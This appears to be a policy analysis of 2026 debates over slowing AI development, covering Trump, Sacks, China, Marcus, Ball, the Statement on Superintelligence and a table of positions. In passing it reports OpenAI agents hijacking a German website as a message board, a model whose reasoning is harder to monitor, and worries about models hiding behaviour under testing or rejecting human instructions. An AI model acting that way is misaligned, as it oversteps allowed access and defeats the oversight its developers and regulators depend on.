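In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump floated further controls on AI, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. In mid-September, on a trip to Ireland, he was unenthusiastic about a slowdown. He said the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*. He also complained that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which, Amodei notes,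 recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Trump does not reject every bar. His administration made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, which led to the most drastic halt of the year. He objects to slowing the American industry as a whole, and he seems to prefer powers he can use at his discretion to rules that apply automatically.

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has a more consistent position. In August he attacked a plan for a testing body modelled on FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers, and named Amodei and Hassabis as the plan's backers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue US driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for approval while China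 overtook the US, and said that regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products.

A queue is a real danger if the testing body has too few staff. But Sacks's argument applies to approval before release, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor a waiting period requires. He would presumably dislike both anyway.

Sacks said in May 2025 that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, though he thought people were exaggerating it without evidence. In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, he said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. A regulator could test for that before release, unless the model's behavior under testing concealed it. Sacks shares part of the concern behind such testing but doesn't want the government to require it.

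### China's foreign ministry

Beijing, like Trump, did not welcome the calls for a slowdown. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Beijing also compared the calls to a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei had given the ministry a reason to object, since his essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the US and the world, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. China could dislike that argument and still accept a limit that applied equally to both countries, but it's unclear from Guo's remarks whether it would.

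Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Ruwitch that the Chinese government does have an interest in AI safety. He thinks what it fears most is a Chinese model attacking one of China's own critical systems. Later in September the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The channel gives each side information about the other's failures but doesn't oblige either to stop anything.

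### Critics who doubt the companies' claims

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that companies exaggerate what they can do. In September he backed two halts. The first, proposed on 4 September in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus 2026), would apply only to OpenAI. He doesn't trust Altman, and he was alarmed that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although its own data showed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. He was finally persuaded by a report that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in which its agents had hijacked a German website to use as a message board.

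Marcus suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has fixed its main problems. He personally wouldn't trust OpenAI until it replaced Altman and Brockman. His proposal is unusual because the release condition concerns the company's leaders as well as its technology. A court or an agency could check whether they had left, but their departure wouldn't make Astra easier to monitor.

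Five days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus 2026), he proposed a broader halt. He wants companies to stop building, or at least stop deploying, what he calls incorrigible AI, which people can't trust to follow human values. He called for a public boycott because he expected governments to do nothing. He thinks the danger comes from AI being too unreliable rather than too clever. He doesn't worry much about extinction, but he does worry about engineered diseases, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

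Read literally, Marcus's proposed pause on deployment is stricter than the Sanders and Casar ban in one respect. Marcus thinks that no system built around a large language model has ever been trustworthy, so his pause would cover products that people already use, while the ban on superintelligence is aimed at more capable systems. Yet he sees no reason to ban superintelligence permanently, and he would lift his own pause once AI could follow instructions reliably and consistently. He doesn't specify how reliable it would have to be. A test might require that a model obey a safety instruction in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts, but someone would have to choose the number and the instructions.

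In 2017, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers to doubt that AI threatens human existence, endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of broad aims for AI research. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures on AI that recursively improves itself. It has a similar aim to Amodei's speed limit, but includes no numerical limit and no enforcer. LeCun refused to sign the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, saying he disagreed with its premise.

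The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also criticised that letter, for focusing on speculative dangers at the expense of present ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued for making society more resilient to AI failures and against policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. On evaluation, they joined a 2024 call for companies to promise not to sue or ban independent researchers who test models in good faith. Such a promise would help outside testers, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that failed.

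Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had written a well-known critique of large language models with two colleagues, also responded to the 2023 letter. They thought its talk of powerful digital minds distracted from the people and companies responsible for present harms. They wanted regulation that forced companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic content and take responsibility for making their products safe. A legislator could make these duties conditions for release, and such a bar would not depend on a model's capability or how much compute it had used.

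These statements by LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor, Gebru and Bender all predate the waiting periods, quotas and blocking powers of 2026, so it would be unfair to treat them as evidence that any of the five supports or opposes those measures.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

The Statement on Superintelligence has the broadest set of signatories of any call for a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published it in October 2025. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon.

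The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but it asked for no restriction. Heads of the leading laboratories have also signed letters about preparing to slow down, but only Musk among them has signed letters asking them not to build something.

Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, opposed the Statement for a more principled reason, arguing that nobody could turn it into workable policy. Nine months later, when he was at OpenAI, he signed the employees' letter. He can defend both decisions because preparing the means to slow down doesn't require a definition of superintelligence.

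The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of American adults. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present approach. The result calls for caution because the institute campaigns for the ban, and because the 64% combines people who want a temporary ban with people who want a permanent one, who would disagree about the Sanders and Casar bill. The poll is good evidence that few Americans support the present approach, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular bar.

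Semafor reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT considered 24 categories of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, before 2030. Someone who accepts those estimates could prefer a cap, a quota or a waiting period, depending on which catastrophe seems most likely and which rule seems enforceable.

### The same measure for different reasons

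The table lists clear public positions on the measures that have divided these camps most. A position on one measure is often a poor predictor of a position on another.

| Measure | Backs it | Calls it too weak | Calls it too strong, or rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down, with no bar named | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Soares, Khanna, Sanders, Häggström | Trump; Zuckerberg, if companies coordinate |
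| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei | Häggström | |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei; Patel, counted from public release | Yoon, Häggström | Le Pogam |
| Testing, with a government power to block a model | Amodei, Obernolte, Trahan | Westover and Sheffield | Sacks, where release needs approval |
| A required ability to shut models down | Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor | | |
| A halt at OpenAI alone | Marcus; Van Hollen, for GPT-6 Astra | | |
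| Laboratories stopping unilaterally | Häggström; Buterin and thezvi, by his account | | Alexander, Amodei |
| A ban on self-improving AI | Khanna; Amodei, for full RSI only | | |
| A pause until federal rules exist | Sanders, Casar | | Amodei |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | | Marcus |
| A ban until science and the public agree | Signers of the Statement, including Hinton and Bannon | | Ball |

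Sacks and Häggström use nearly the same argument to reach opposite conclusions. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks said Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks its technology could wipe people out. Häggström also thinks that Amodei's stated beliefs oblige him to stop. But Häggström shares the fear and wants the company to act on it, while Sacks thinks the fear is exaggerated and uses the contradiction to discredit Anthropic's case for regulation.

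The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control its own regulator, is just as widely shared. Sacks expects the big companies to use the rules to keep smaller rivals out, while Westover and Sheffield expect them to use the rules to look safe and carry on as before. Both could be right, but the remedies conflict. Exempting smaller companies would address part of Sacks's complaint, and stricter rules for everyone would address Westover and Sheffield's.

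Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, considers a coordinated slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests that governments could instead make companies more responsible for the risks they create and limit the electricity, water and other resources available to data centres. The resource limits are close to one of Sanders's ideas, though his March draft would halt the construction of new data centres altogether. A limit on electricity is easier to check than a promise about research, but it would also restrict harmless uses of AI and do nothing about the chips already running.

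Embedded evaluators won the most agreement, though that agreement also weakened over who would control them. Amodei and Altman promised them, and the White House accord recommended something similar. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that until the companies publish firm commitments, the evaluators' access remains voluntary and under the company's control. Lieu objected that evaluators will have limited effect if a company can't control its models.

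His own demand, that developers be able to switch their models off, may have the widest potential support. It fits Marcus's complaint about unreliable machines, Sacks's worry about models that reject instructions, and Altman and Brockman's insistence that people remain in control. It would be easier to agree on than a waiting period, probably because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Disagreement would start over who may switch the models off.
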